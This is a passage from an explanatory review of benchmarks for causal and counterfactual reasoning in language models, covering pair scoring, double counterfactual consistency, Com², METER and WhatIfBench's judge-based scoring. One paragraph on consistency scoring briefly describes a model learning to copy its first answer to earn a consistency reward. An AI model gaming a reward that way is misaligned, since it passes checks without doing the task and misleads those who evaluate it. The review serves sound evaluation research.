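Benchmark builders can also write pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have opposite answers. In the bridge questions, for example, the ferry carries either customers only or lorries as well. A model that always answers that the shops will close gets one question in each pair right. It scores 50% if each question is marked separately, but 0% if it must get both questions in a pair right to earn a point.

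*COM2SENSE* (2021) introduced scoring by pairs, in which a model must judge both statements in a pair correctly, with about 4,000 pairs of true and false statements. In its example, a model judges three of six statements correctly but gets only one of the three pairs right, so it scores 50% on statements and 33% on pairs. The best models of the time judged about 71% of single statements and about 51% of pairs correctly.

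The second figure is almost exactly what a model would score if it got each statement right with probability 0.71, independently of the other (0.71² = 0.504). With 71% accuracy on single statements, its score on pairs could range from 42%, if it never got both wrong, to 71%, if it always got both right or both wrong.

Different kinds of behaviour can produce the same two numbers, so we can't conclude from them that the models understood nothing about what the two statements had in common.

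| Behaviour | Share of pairs | Contribution to single score | Contribution to pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands both statements | 42% | 42 | 42 |
| Gives both the same answer | 22% | 11 | 0 |
| Guesses each one separately | 36% | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 100% | 71 | 51 |

A model like this would understand much, although less than 71% suggests. To distinguish it from a model whose answers are independent, a benchmark builder could ask about each pair several times in different words. The model should keep getting a pair right if it understands it, but not if it is guessing.

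The HellaSwag-Pro results show the same pattern. GPT-4o answered 90.0% of the original questions and 76.1% of the variants correctly. If these successes were independent, it would get both questions in a pair right 68.5% of the time, and it did so 69.3% of the time. Getting the original right therefore barely predicted getting the variant right, although both drew on the same knowledge.

The paper gives a score of 91.0% for people, but this can't be the same measure applied to the same answers, because people who are wrong on 4.0% of originals and 3.1% of variants must get both right at least 92.9% of the time. The score listed for guessing, 0.0015%, is the probability of getting an original and all seven of its variants right (0.25⁸), whereas the probability for a single pair would be 6.25%. If the human score also required all eight answers to be right, the gap between people and GPT-4o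 is larger than the difference between their listed scores.

#### Training on one half of each pair

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of questions to test training methods. Each pair concerns three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. One question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the other asks whether the monsoon will increase both (yes). The model is trained on one question from each pair and tested on the other, so it will be wrong if it copies the answer to the most similar question it has seen.

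Models can't work out the answer from the template alone either, because half the pairs use events with a different causal structure, such as typing practice, typing speed and the week of the city budget. Practice increases speed, so the answer to the first question is now yes, and budget week causes neither, so the answer to the second is no. Separate sets cover chains, in which one event affects another through a third, and colliders, in which two separate causes have the same effect.

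Wang, Zhu and Li tested only one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 1,000 questions of each kind. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning steps, gradually removed | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

They attribute the low scores after answers-only training to the model's reliance on similar wording. But a model that only copied the answer to the matching question would have scored close to 0%. The actual scores were close to the untrained model's, which suggests that the model learned very little from the answers, or that copying lowered its scores about as much as learning raised them.

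The high scores could also come from memorization. The reasoning steps in the training data include the causal structure, for example that no causal path leads from the first event to the second, and the test question concerns the same three events. A model could therefore apply what it learned in training about umbrellas and traffic to the test question. This takes more than word matching, but the model doesn't have to work out the causal structure itself. It could even get every test question right by reversing the memorized answer to the matching training question.

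Wang, Zhu and Li could close both loopholes by keeping some sets of events out of training altogether, asking both questions about each of these sets in the test, and giving credit only when both answers are correct. The benchmark's questions would suit this test, which could also be used on larger models without any training.

### Undoing a change

Writing pairs of questions takes work because someone has to determine both answers. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a test called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. Its first and third answers should match.

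They write a question as (T, Z), where T is the element that changes and Z is everything else. T is 0 in the original question and 1 after the change. If Ŷ is the model's answer and Ŷ′ its answer after undoing the change, the sequence is

Ŷ(0, Z) → do(T = 1) → Ŷ(1, Z) → do(T = 0) → Ŷ′(0, Z),

and the score for the question is

DCC(T, Z) = 1 if Ŷ(0, Z) = Ŷ′(0, Z), and 0 otherwise.

A model's overall score is its average over all questions. In the bridge example, the model might first answer that some shops close. It then adds a ferry that carries customers and lorries, and answers that the shops survive. Finally, it removes the ferry and should again answer that some shops close.

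Lin and colleagues tested six small open models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, on mathematics and programming problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models had higher accuracy than consistency. On a set of short programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that models had memorized the problems. This is plausible, but a model can also fail because it is bad at writing the altered questions. In the published failures, the models did not undo the change correctly, and one merely restated it.

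The definition leaves out the middle answer, the only one about a changed situation. A model that answers "some shops close" all three times therefore gets full marks. A model can also copy its first answer, because it normally writes all three in one response. Lin and colleagues warn about copying when they use the score as a training reward, since a model can learn that it only needs matching answers. They recommend stopping the training early or, if the risk is serious, generating the three answers separately. Neither remedy helps with a model that never changes its answer, so a benchmark builder should also check the middle one, which requires an answer key after all.

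Undoing a change is harder in a story than in a mathematics problem. Restoring a number gives back exactly the same problem, but if a town starts a ferry and then cancels it, some customers may have moved to the other side of the river in the meantime. The last step must therefore change the story so that the ferry never ran.

A model can also lose evidence when it changes a condition and then reverses the change. In the garden story, plants that a neighbour finds uncovered have a 0.05 chance of dying, compared with 0.30 for plants that were deliberately uncovered. If the model covers the plants and then uncovers them again, it should return to 0.05 only if it keeps the information about how the neighbour first found them. Lin and colleagues' prompt avoids this problem by telling the model to restore the question to its original state, but do(T = 0) alone would not.

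### Contradicting what the model knows

Models may struggle most with changes that make their usual knowledge false. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on logical arguments whose conclusions were either true in the real world or false, such as that pigs are birds. The models were told to reason only from the premises. They averaged 72% when the conclusion matched known facts and 58% when it didn't.

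Negation widened the gap, to more than 30 points for some types of argument, but longer arguments did not. The gap halved to 7 points when the researchers asked the models whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed from the premises. The models seem to have had much of the necessary logical ability, but the believability of the conclusion interfered with their use of it, as it often does in people. The newest model tested was o3-mini, and the test measured logical rather than causal reasoning.

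Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested the same difficulty with causal questions in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 ("thinking" mode) one causal fact, then asked a yes-or-no question that required combining that fact with knowledge from their training.

| The new fact | Example | Question | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
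| Agrees with known facts | Heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds to them | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts them | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | Close to 50% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the models had almost no success with contradictions. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on added facts to about 90%, but improved its accuracy on contradictory ones only slightly. GPT-5 was almost always right when the new fact was unrelated to the question.

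In the cactus example, if heavy rain makes deserts expand, cacti have more room. But heavy rain also rots their roots, and the new fact doesn't change that. The question doesn't specify how much of the real world still applies, so two careful readers could give different answers. If many items are like this, their ambiguity partly explains a score near 50%.

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues found a similar fall with stories. They took causal chains from CauseNet and asked models whether one event in a story caused another. Some stories used sentences from the web, and a language model wrote the others. A story counted as a conflict if the model, when asked beforehand, had answered that the causal effect was atypical.

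| Stories | Asked directly (%) | Asked to reason first (%) | Read from the model's graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model-written, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

The researchers conclude that the model falls back on its own knowledge and ignores the story. For some items, though, the model's answer may have been right. In one of the conflicts between the story and the model's knowledge, a chain of several links connects streambank erosion to higher prices. Xiong and colleagues found earlier that many chains from CauseNet break even though each link is believable. Selecting effects that a model rates as atypical is a good way to collect such chains, yet the answer key still counts "yes" as correct for them. The graph scores don't resolve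 this, because the model was told to arrange all the events in one chain and had no way to indicate doubt that the first event causes the last.

To check whether the model's errors are real, researchers could ask people who haven't seen the chains the direct questions about the conflicting stories. Mostly "yes" answers would confirm that they are.

Among studies that change a premise, the one by Wang, Du and colleagues tests the newest models. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The study also counted how many of each model's weak answers drifted from the premise, for example by slipping back into assumptions that hold only in the real world. This happened in 14.5% of weak answers from GPT-5.5 and in 30% to 39% of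 those from the other five models. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common than drift for every model and affected about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers, so the strongest model had more trouble reasoning from an unusual premise than keeping to it.

### If a model passed every test

A model that had stored a very large number of general rules, such as "if one route to an outcome is blocked, check whether another is open", could cope with hidden details, fresh articles, backwards stories, matched pairs and false premises. Yang and colleagues would probably want more, since they look for abstraction and imagination beyond the retrieval of knowledge. But most people would say that a person who applies general rules to new situations is reasoning, and it would be odd to hold a model to a different standard.

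If the remaining disagreement is about what happens inside the model, researchers would have to change the model's internal activity and check whether its answers change accordingly, because asking it more questions can't resolve the disagreement. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran a similar test by changing written reasoning steps.

Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability being tested, either. GPT-4o could extract the right order of events from a story told in reverse and then answer as if it hadn't. This failure to use an ability is a serious weakness in a model that people consult directly, but a different prompt may fix it. Researchers should therefore try several prompts to find out what a model can do, and ask questions the way users do if they want to know what users will experience.

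For most purposes, it is useful to know whether a model will predict the effects of a change it has not been tested on. A benchmark builder could investigate this with larger families of items. In the bridge story, the ferry may or may not carry customers, may or may not carry lorries, and may be blue or white, which makes eight versions. The shops survive only in the two versions where the ferry carries both customers and lorries. A model that always predicts closures is right on six of the eight, or 75%, but it fails the family because passing requires all eight answers to be correct. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

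To pass, a model has to combine two conditions and ignore a third detail. Ten such details, each with two possible values, would give 1,024 versions of one short story. That is far more than anyone is likely to have written down, so a model that got them all right would probably not be relying on remembered answers. The builder would still have to make sure each version has a clear answer, which becomes harder in everyday stories with every detail added.

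## Scoring answers and interpreting the results

The same answers can get very different scores under different rules, as with the eight versions of the bridge story, so readers need to know the rule to interpret a score. On most Com² items, a model picks one option and is either right or wrong. Decision items are harder to score because they can have several correct answers.

### Partial credit in Com²

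On a decision item, a model that picks only some of the correct options gets a fraction of a point, and a model that picks any wrong option gets nothing. The correct answers to the balloon question are A, C and E. The table compares the Com² rule with two common alternatives.

| Options picked | Com² rule | All or nothing | Right picks minus wrong picks, divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
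| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, E | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

A model that picks A, B, C and E has selected every correct answer, but under the Com² rule it scores lower than a model that picks only A and C.

This rule rewards caution. Suppose a model gives A and C a 100% chance of being correct, B and D a 0% chance, and E a probability p. If it leaves E out, it scores 2/3 when E is correct and 1 when E is wrong, or 1 − p/3 on average. If it includes E, it scores p on average. Including E raises its average score only if p > 1 − p/3, or p > 0.75. A model that gives E a 70% chance of being correct should leave it out. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it should include E whenever p is above 0.5.

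Users sometimes want a cautious model, and giving zero for any wrong choice can then make sense. Letting the passengers control the balloon would be a disaster, so a model that recommends it along with three good precautions deserves no credit. But a model that recommends the same three precautions and insuring the balloon would also score zero, even though the insurance is harmless. Benchmark builders could label each wrong option as harmful or merely useless, and give zero only when a model picks a harmful one.

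The rule also changes the chance level. With five options, three of them correct, a model that picks one at random scores 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20 on average, and a model that picks three at random scores 0.10. A low decision score could therefore come from an inability to tell correct options from wrong ones, picking too few options, or picking too many. To distinguish these causes, a builder should publish the average number of options each model picks and the share of its answers that include a wrong one.

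### The flat scores on interventions

Xiong and colleagues' results are for models from around 2024. The models scored between 68% and 84% on direct questions, and most scored near 70% on counterfactual questions. On intervention questions, every model, from one with a billion parameters to GPT-4o, scored between 24% and 34%.

With four options, a guesser scores 25%. The 95% margin of error for a score of 30% on 500 items is

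1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500) ≈ 0.04,

or about four points, so a guesser would usually land between 21% and 29%. The weakest models can't be told apart from guessers, and the best are only slightly better. It's also odd that size made so little difference, since GPT-4o knows far more about the world than a model with a billion parameters.

One explanation is that models of the time could not handle interventions. Xiong and colleagues argue that models fall into "thinking traps" in uncommon situations, such as that of a basketball player who is short of calcium. A trapped model would read that a ferry brings customers to the shops and still answer that the shops close. But a model that always fell into the trap would score close to zero, not 25%.

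METER's results also don't fit the explanation that models are generally unable to reason about interventions. GPT-4o answered 78.0% of METER's five-option intervention questions correctly. Adjusted for guessing, that is (78 − 20) / 80, or about 73%, whereas the best adjusted score on Com² interventions is (34 − 25) / 75, or 12%. The two tasks aren't the same, because METER's questions come with a passage to reason from. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on METER, and intervention scores rose from 31.3% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 71.5% for one with 32 billion.

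Faulty answer keys would explain the flat scores better. In the question about the meteor shower, three of the four options look like events from the same chain, but only one counts as correct. A knowledgeable model could reject the fourth option but would still have to guess among the other three, so it would average 33% on items like this, compared with 25% for a model that knew nothing. If most intervention items had this fault, nearly all models would score between 25% and 33%, whatever their ability, which is almost exactly the published range. But one item isn't enough to show that most of the others have the same fault.

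The wording of the prompt may also contribute. Models are told to choose the "most plausible" option, but the answer key comes from the less likely of two chains. If the new event blocks the common chain, the less likely outcome becomes the most plausible one left, so the instruction and the key agree. If the new event blocks nothing, as with the snapped twig, the usual outcome is still the most plausible, and a model that follows the instruction will be marked wrong.

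Interventions were harder than counterfactuals on Com², the reverse of Pearl's ranking. This is weaker evidence of bad answer keys than the flatness is, because the same order can occur with exact keys. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers turned school mathematics problems into structural causal models and computed the answers. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got 14.1% of the intervention questions right and 23.1% of the counterfactual ones. Extra training on invented causal models raised its counterfactual score to 36.4% but its intervention score only to 15.8%.

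#### An experiment to separate the explanations

Ten people could answer 100 randomly chosen intervention items without seeing the causal graphs. Five would get the original wording, and the other five would get "Now that the new event has happened, which outcome is most likely?" Several models would answer both versions.

| Main cause of the low scores | People, original wording | People, new wording | Models, new wording |
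|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't handle interventions | Mostly match the key | Mostly match the key | Still near 30% |
| The keys are faulty | Often reject the key | Often reject the key | Still near 30% |
| The wording misleads | Often reject the key | Mostly match the key | Clearly higher |

If the causes are mixed, the answers to individual items would show which items need a new answer key and which need only new wording. The published human check can't replace this experiment because its annotators had the graphs.

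Anyone with the models' saved answers could first run a test that takes less work. Two models that are guessing choose the same wrong option on about a third of the items they both get wrong. If GPT-4o and another strong model did so on 80% of such items, they would not be guessing. People would then have to read the items where the models agreed and decide whether the models share a mistake or the answer key is wrong.

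Until someone does this, the Com²-main average would be better without interventions. GPT-4o-mini averages 59.5% over all five types, but would average 66.5% without interventions, on which it scores 31.4%.

### Newer models on Com²

Wizwand's *Causal Reasoning on Com2* (2026), a page on a website that collects benchmark scores, lists results for a few newer models: 79.8% for Qwen3-32B, 79.6% for Olmo3.1-32B-Instruct, 75.5% for Qwen3-8B and 72.9% for Qwen3-4B. The best average Xiong and colleagues reported for Com²-main was 61.4%.

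The two sets of scores may not be comparable, because Wizwand gives one number per model and doesn't specify the question types. If 79.8% were the average over all five types, and Qwen3-32B still scored only 34% on interventions, it would have to average 91% on the other four. Even Qwen3-4B would have to average 83% on them. So either these small models are much better at the intervention items than GPT-4o was, or the list covers only some of the types. A breakdown by type would settle this. It would also be useful evidence about the flat column, because if a 4-billion-parameter model now does well on interventions, the answer keys must follow some pattern that a model can learn.

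The list also includes models with extra training in causal reasoning. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) introduces UNICO, a method for generating many kinds of causal training questions with exactly computed answers, and reports substantial gains on causal benchmarks, but the changes on Com² are small. Training with UNICO raised Qwen3-8B from 75.5% to 78.3% and Qwen3-4B from 72.9% to 74.6%, but lowered Olmo3-7B from 77.6% to 76.7%. Training on computed answers may be poor preparation for Com² because its answer key consists of a language model's predictions of what would probably happen.

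Researchers have also tried newer models on the detective-story interventions in Com²-hard. *MentorCollab* (2026) describes a method in which a large model gives a smaller one short pieces of reasoning at selected points. It uses Xiong and colleagues' original prompt for these items. Wizwand's *Commonsense Reasoning on Com^2-hard Intervention (test)* (2026) lists a score of 54.77% for both Qwen3-8B-Base alone and one version of the MentorCollab method.

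The other three scores on that page, for smaller models with various kinds of help, are 13.69%, 8.3% and 4.98%. All three are below the 20% expected from guessing among five suspects, so the scoring program probably couldn't find a valid answer in many of the responses. All the listed percentages also match whole numbers of correct answers out of 241, which suggests that the researchers used only part of the 418 items. Small differences in how researchers run a benchmark can affect scores as much as the choice of model.

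### Why METER has a different order of difficulty

In METER, scores fall from each level to the next. These are the percentages of correct answers without worked examples.

| Model | Finding a stated cause or effect | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.5 | 31.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
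| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |

A model with 4 billion parameters does about as well as one with 32 billion at the lowest level, but trails it by 18 points at the two higher levels. Part of the remaining difficulty is identifying what sort of answer the question calls for. A few worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score from 73.1% to 77.5%.

The word "counterfactual" refers to different tasks in the two benchmarks. In Com², the answer to a counterfactual question is often the opposite of what happened, such as the shops surviving because the bridge stayed open. A model can answer by reasoning forwards from the new event, much as it would for a direct question. Most models got similar scores on direct and counterfactual questions.

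To make the questions less predictable, Li and colleagues prompt Gemini 2.5 Pro to make a "specific and imaginative" change to the past rather than merely negate an event. The correct answer should be an "insightful inference" about the most significant difference the change would have made. In the sample about Aimery of Cyprus, the Pope still writes a letter but uses a lesser title. There is no obvious opposite outcome, and several consequences are defensible. Such questions are harder to answer, but it is also harder to write an answer key that everyone would accept.

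METER and Com² also differ in their intervention questions. A METER intervention question adds a plausible action to the situation in the passage and asks for its likely effect, which is close to an ordinary prediction. In Com², the correct answer is supposed to be what happens when the likely outcome is impossible. The lowest levels aren't equivalent either, because METER's questions ask for a stated cause or effect and Com²'s ask for a predicted one.

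#### What the wrong answers suggest

Models also choose different types of distractor at different levels of METER. Unfounded statements made up 28.9% of the wrong options chosen by Gemini 3 Flash at the lowest level and 50.5% at the counterfactual level. The share of statements that contradict the passage or the question rose from 12.0% to 26.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that models become less faithful to the passage at higher levels.

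That may be partly true, but the correct answers at those levels are also predictions that go beyond the passage. Aimery's concessions to the archdiocese, like his appeal to the Emperor, aren't in the text. When a model chooses an unfounded statement, it may have invented something, or it may have made a reasonable prediction that differs from Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Li and colleagues also marked the sentences containing the evidence in a sample of 500 items, then blocked Qwen3-4B from carrying information from these sentences to the answer options. Blocking this in the first 24 layers (processing stages) reduced accuracy at the lowest level from 82.7% to 57.9%, but accuracy on interventions stayed at about 53%. Li and colleagues infer that the model relies on its own knowledge instead of the evidence for the higher levels.

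The experiment shows that the model didn't use those sentences the way it did at the lowest level, but it can't show whether the questions required them. If a reader could predict the effect of an intervention from the question and general knowledge alone, ignoring the evidence would do no harm. Giving people the questions without the passages would show how many items can be answered this way.

In another test, Li and colleagues repeated the evidence sentences in the prompt. This raised three small models' scores on counterfactuals by 1.3 to 2.6 points. The paper's figure of 4.6% for the same change is a relative improvement. The models also chose options with cause and effect reversed more often, perhaps because these options share so many words with the evidence.

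### Models that reason at length

Xiong et al. and Li et al. seem to disagree about whether longer reasoning helps. Xiong et al. warn that models can still fall into thinking traps when they use more computation to answer. They also report that slow thinking reduces the difficulty, but the models in that experiment received traces that often contained the answer.

METER offers a cleaner comparison because Qwen3-Next comes in two versions of the same size, an ordinary instruction-following model and one trained to reason at length before it answers.

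| Level | Ordinary | Reasoning | Ordinary, with worked examples | Reasoning, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cause or effect | 89.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 90.5 |
| Intervention | 75.1 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 82.5 |
| Counterfactual | 64.5 | 70.6 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

The reasoning version scores higher at every level. Without worked examples, its advantage grows from less than one point at the lowest level to six points on counterfactuals. This makes sense, since finding a stated cause takes little reasoning.

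Telling an ordinary model to think step by step doesn't have the same effect. GPT-4o got slightly worse at all three levels, and the ordinary Qwen3-Next lost almost four points at the lowest level, but Llama-3.3-70B gained five points on counterfactuals. Li and colleagues suggest that written steps can introduce errors when a model already has an efficient way to reach the answer.

The findings are compatible if longer reasoning helps only when the text supplies facts to reason from. A METER passage contains facts against which a model can check each option. A Com² question is usually only a sentence or two, so a model that reasons for longer may make up more details, as GPT-4o-mini did with Sarah's symptoms. If the answer key for an intervention item is wrong, longer reasoning won't help a model match it.

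### Scoring free-form answers

Many of the problems above come from having one official answer. Wang and colleagues avoid this in WhatIfBench, where a model writes an explanation in its own words and no single conclusion counts as correct. They collected 611 questions from websites such as *xkcd What If* and AlternateHistory and kept 220 after review. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

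A method called PRISM scores the answers using another language model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 splits each answer into short claims and builds a graph of how the answer connects them, then judges each causal link in the graph. Separately, it marks the whole answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question.

Suppose a model is asked what would have happened if Elmford had kept its bridge open in 2019, and it answers, "Because the bridge stayed open, drivers kept passing the shops, so the shops kept their customers. That kept both of them in business. The town held its first food festival the next summer." GPT-5.4 might extract four causal links from this answer.

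| Link | Does the answer support it? |
|---|---|
| Bridge stays open → drivers pass the shops | Yes |
| Drivers pass the shops → shops keep their customers | Yes |
| Shops keep their customers → both stay in business | Yes |
| Both stay in business → the town holds a festival | No, it only puts one after the other |

The link score, which Wang and colleagues call the Process Metric (PM), is the share of links that the answer supports:

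PM = supported links / all causal links = 3/4 = 0.75.

For the Rubric Metric (RM), GPT-5.4 gives each of n criteria a whole-number score S from 1 to 10, and

RM = (S₁ + … + Sₙ) / 10n.

The rubric for Elmford might have four criteria. The answer could get 8 for keeping to the premise, 6 for explaining how the bridge affects trade, 1 for considering why the town closed it, and 3 for dealing with uncertainty. That makes 18 out of 40, or 0.45. The final score is the average of PM and RM, which is 0.60 here.

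#### Support is not truth

The link score measures whether the answer clearly states a causal connection, not whether the connection is real. GPT-5.4 has instructions to ignore outside knowledge and to reject a link that the answer merely makes plausible. The following answer would get a PM of 1.00 because it states both links explicitly: "Because the bridge stayed open, the river froze. Because the river froze, both shops made a fortune selling skates." An answer that leaves a true connection implicit would lose credit.

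The rubric is supposed to catch nonsense, but averaging the two scores limits its effect on the final score. If the skating answer got an RM of 0.15, its final score would be 57.5%, higher than the 56.3% Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on the real questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PM doesn't measure real-world truth, and they report PM and RM separately. Multiplying the two scores would be a better way to combine them, or GPT-5.4 could also judge whether each link is plausible.

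PM also has no fixed number of links, so an answer with only two links, both clear, scores 100%, while one with 15 clear links out of 20 scores 75%. The parser makes mistakes too. Human checkers found that 89% to 92% of the links it extracted were valid, so a perfectly written answer might still lose credit for links its author never intended.

#### What the rubric rewards

In one published example, a model was asked what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. It sensibly predicted a modest military benefit, because industrial production and logistics mattered more, and a larger effect on women's position after the war. GPT-5.4 scored the answer 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, for an RM of 0.50.

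The answer got its lowest score for not explaining what earlier change in American society would have made the policy possible. It also lost credit for not mentioning Soviet women pilots. The policy is a premise of the question, and the prompt's only instruction is to answer "carefully and directly", though a historian might well want both points. Because the model never sees the rubric, RM depends partly on whether it guesses what an examiner would want covered.

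It is difficult to say how good GPT-5.5's winning score of 64.62% is, because GPT-5.4, which grades the answers, has instructions to give the lower mark when two seem possible, and Wang and colleagues don't report a score for answers written by people. An expert might score 90% or 70%. They did test answers that only restated the question, which scored 6.04%. Four small models scored between 40.8% and 44.4%, so the scale separates weak models from strong ones.

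#### How far to trust the judge

Wang and colleagues compared PRISM's scores with those of human judges. The final scores had a correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.937 between human judges. They differed by 5.9 points on average, compared with 3.7 between human judges. Rank correlation was weakest for the rubric, at 0.726 compared with 0.888 between human judges, so PRISM is less reliable for comparing how well two answers cover a question. Averaging over 220 questions should cancel out much of the error in single answers, but not a consistent preference for one style.

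GPT-5.4 might favour GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score all six models again.

| Model | Score from GPT-5.4 | Score from Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 53.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 52.4 |

Both judges ranked the models in the same order, and the Claude judge put GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead of the Claude model than the other judge did. This is good evidence that the judges don't favour models from their own family. They could still share preferences that people don't have, and both used the same rubrics.

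Answer length doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.5's lead. When Wang and colleagues asked it for longer or shorter answers, its score changed by less than a point, and the shorter answers scored highest. CausalCoT, a prompt designed for causal reasoning, added 2.6 points overall. It raised the link score on history and society from 57.4 to 68.3 but lowered it on science and technology from 72.8 to 64.0.

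#### Different rankings on different benchmarks

The same six models also took two tests with fixed answers. On IfQA, whose questions have a counterfactual premise and a short factual answer, they scored between 89.7% and 93.0%. On CounterBench, which uses invented words such as "Ziklo", they scored between 76.7% and 85.7%. The 2024 models in the original CounterBench study scored much lower, at most 68.0% without special instructions.

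Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA, last on CounterBench and fifth on WhatIfBench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench and fourth on WhatIfBench. The IfQA scores are so close that their order may mean little, but the other differences suggest that a model can follow causal rules well without being equally good at explaining what would happen in the world.

Wang and colleagues also compared the rankings with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability. The rank correlation was 0.94 for WhatIfBench, 0.37 for CounterBench and 0.09 for IfQA. With six models, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. The high correlation could mean that WhatIfBench is a good test, or that it mostly measures general knowledge and the ability to write a thorough essay and adds little about causal reasoning. Scoring the same models' essays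 on questions with no counterfactual premise would help to distinguish between these explanations.

All the leading models in these studies now have successors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best in METER, had been replaced by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the time of WhatIfBench, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Anyone can add a new model's score to an old table if the benchmark is multiple choice. PRISM's judge, however, will eventually be out of date too, and replacing it can change the scores, as it did by 1.6 points for Qwen3-Max. Researchers should therefore keep the old answers so that a new judge can score them alongside the new ones.
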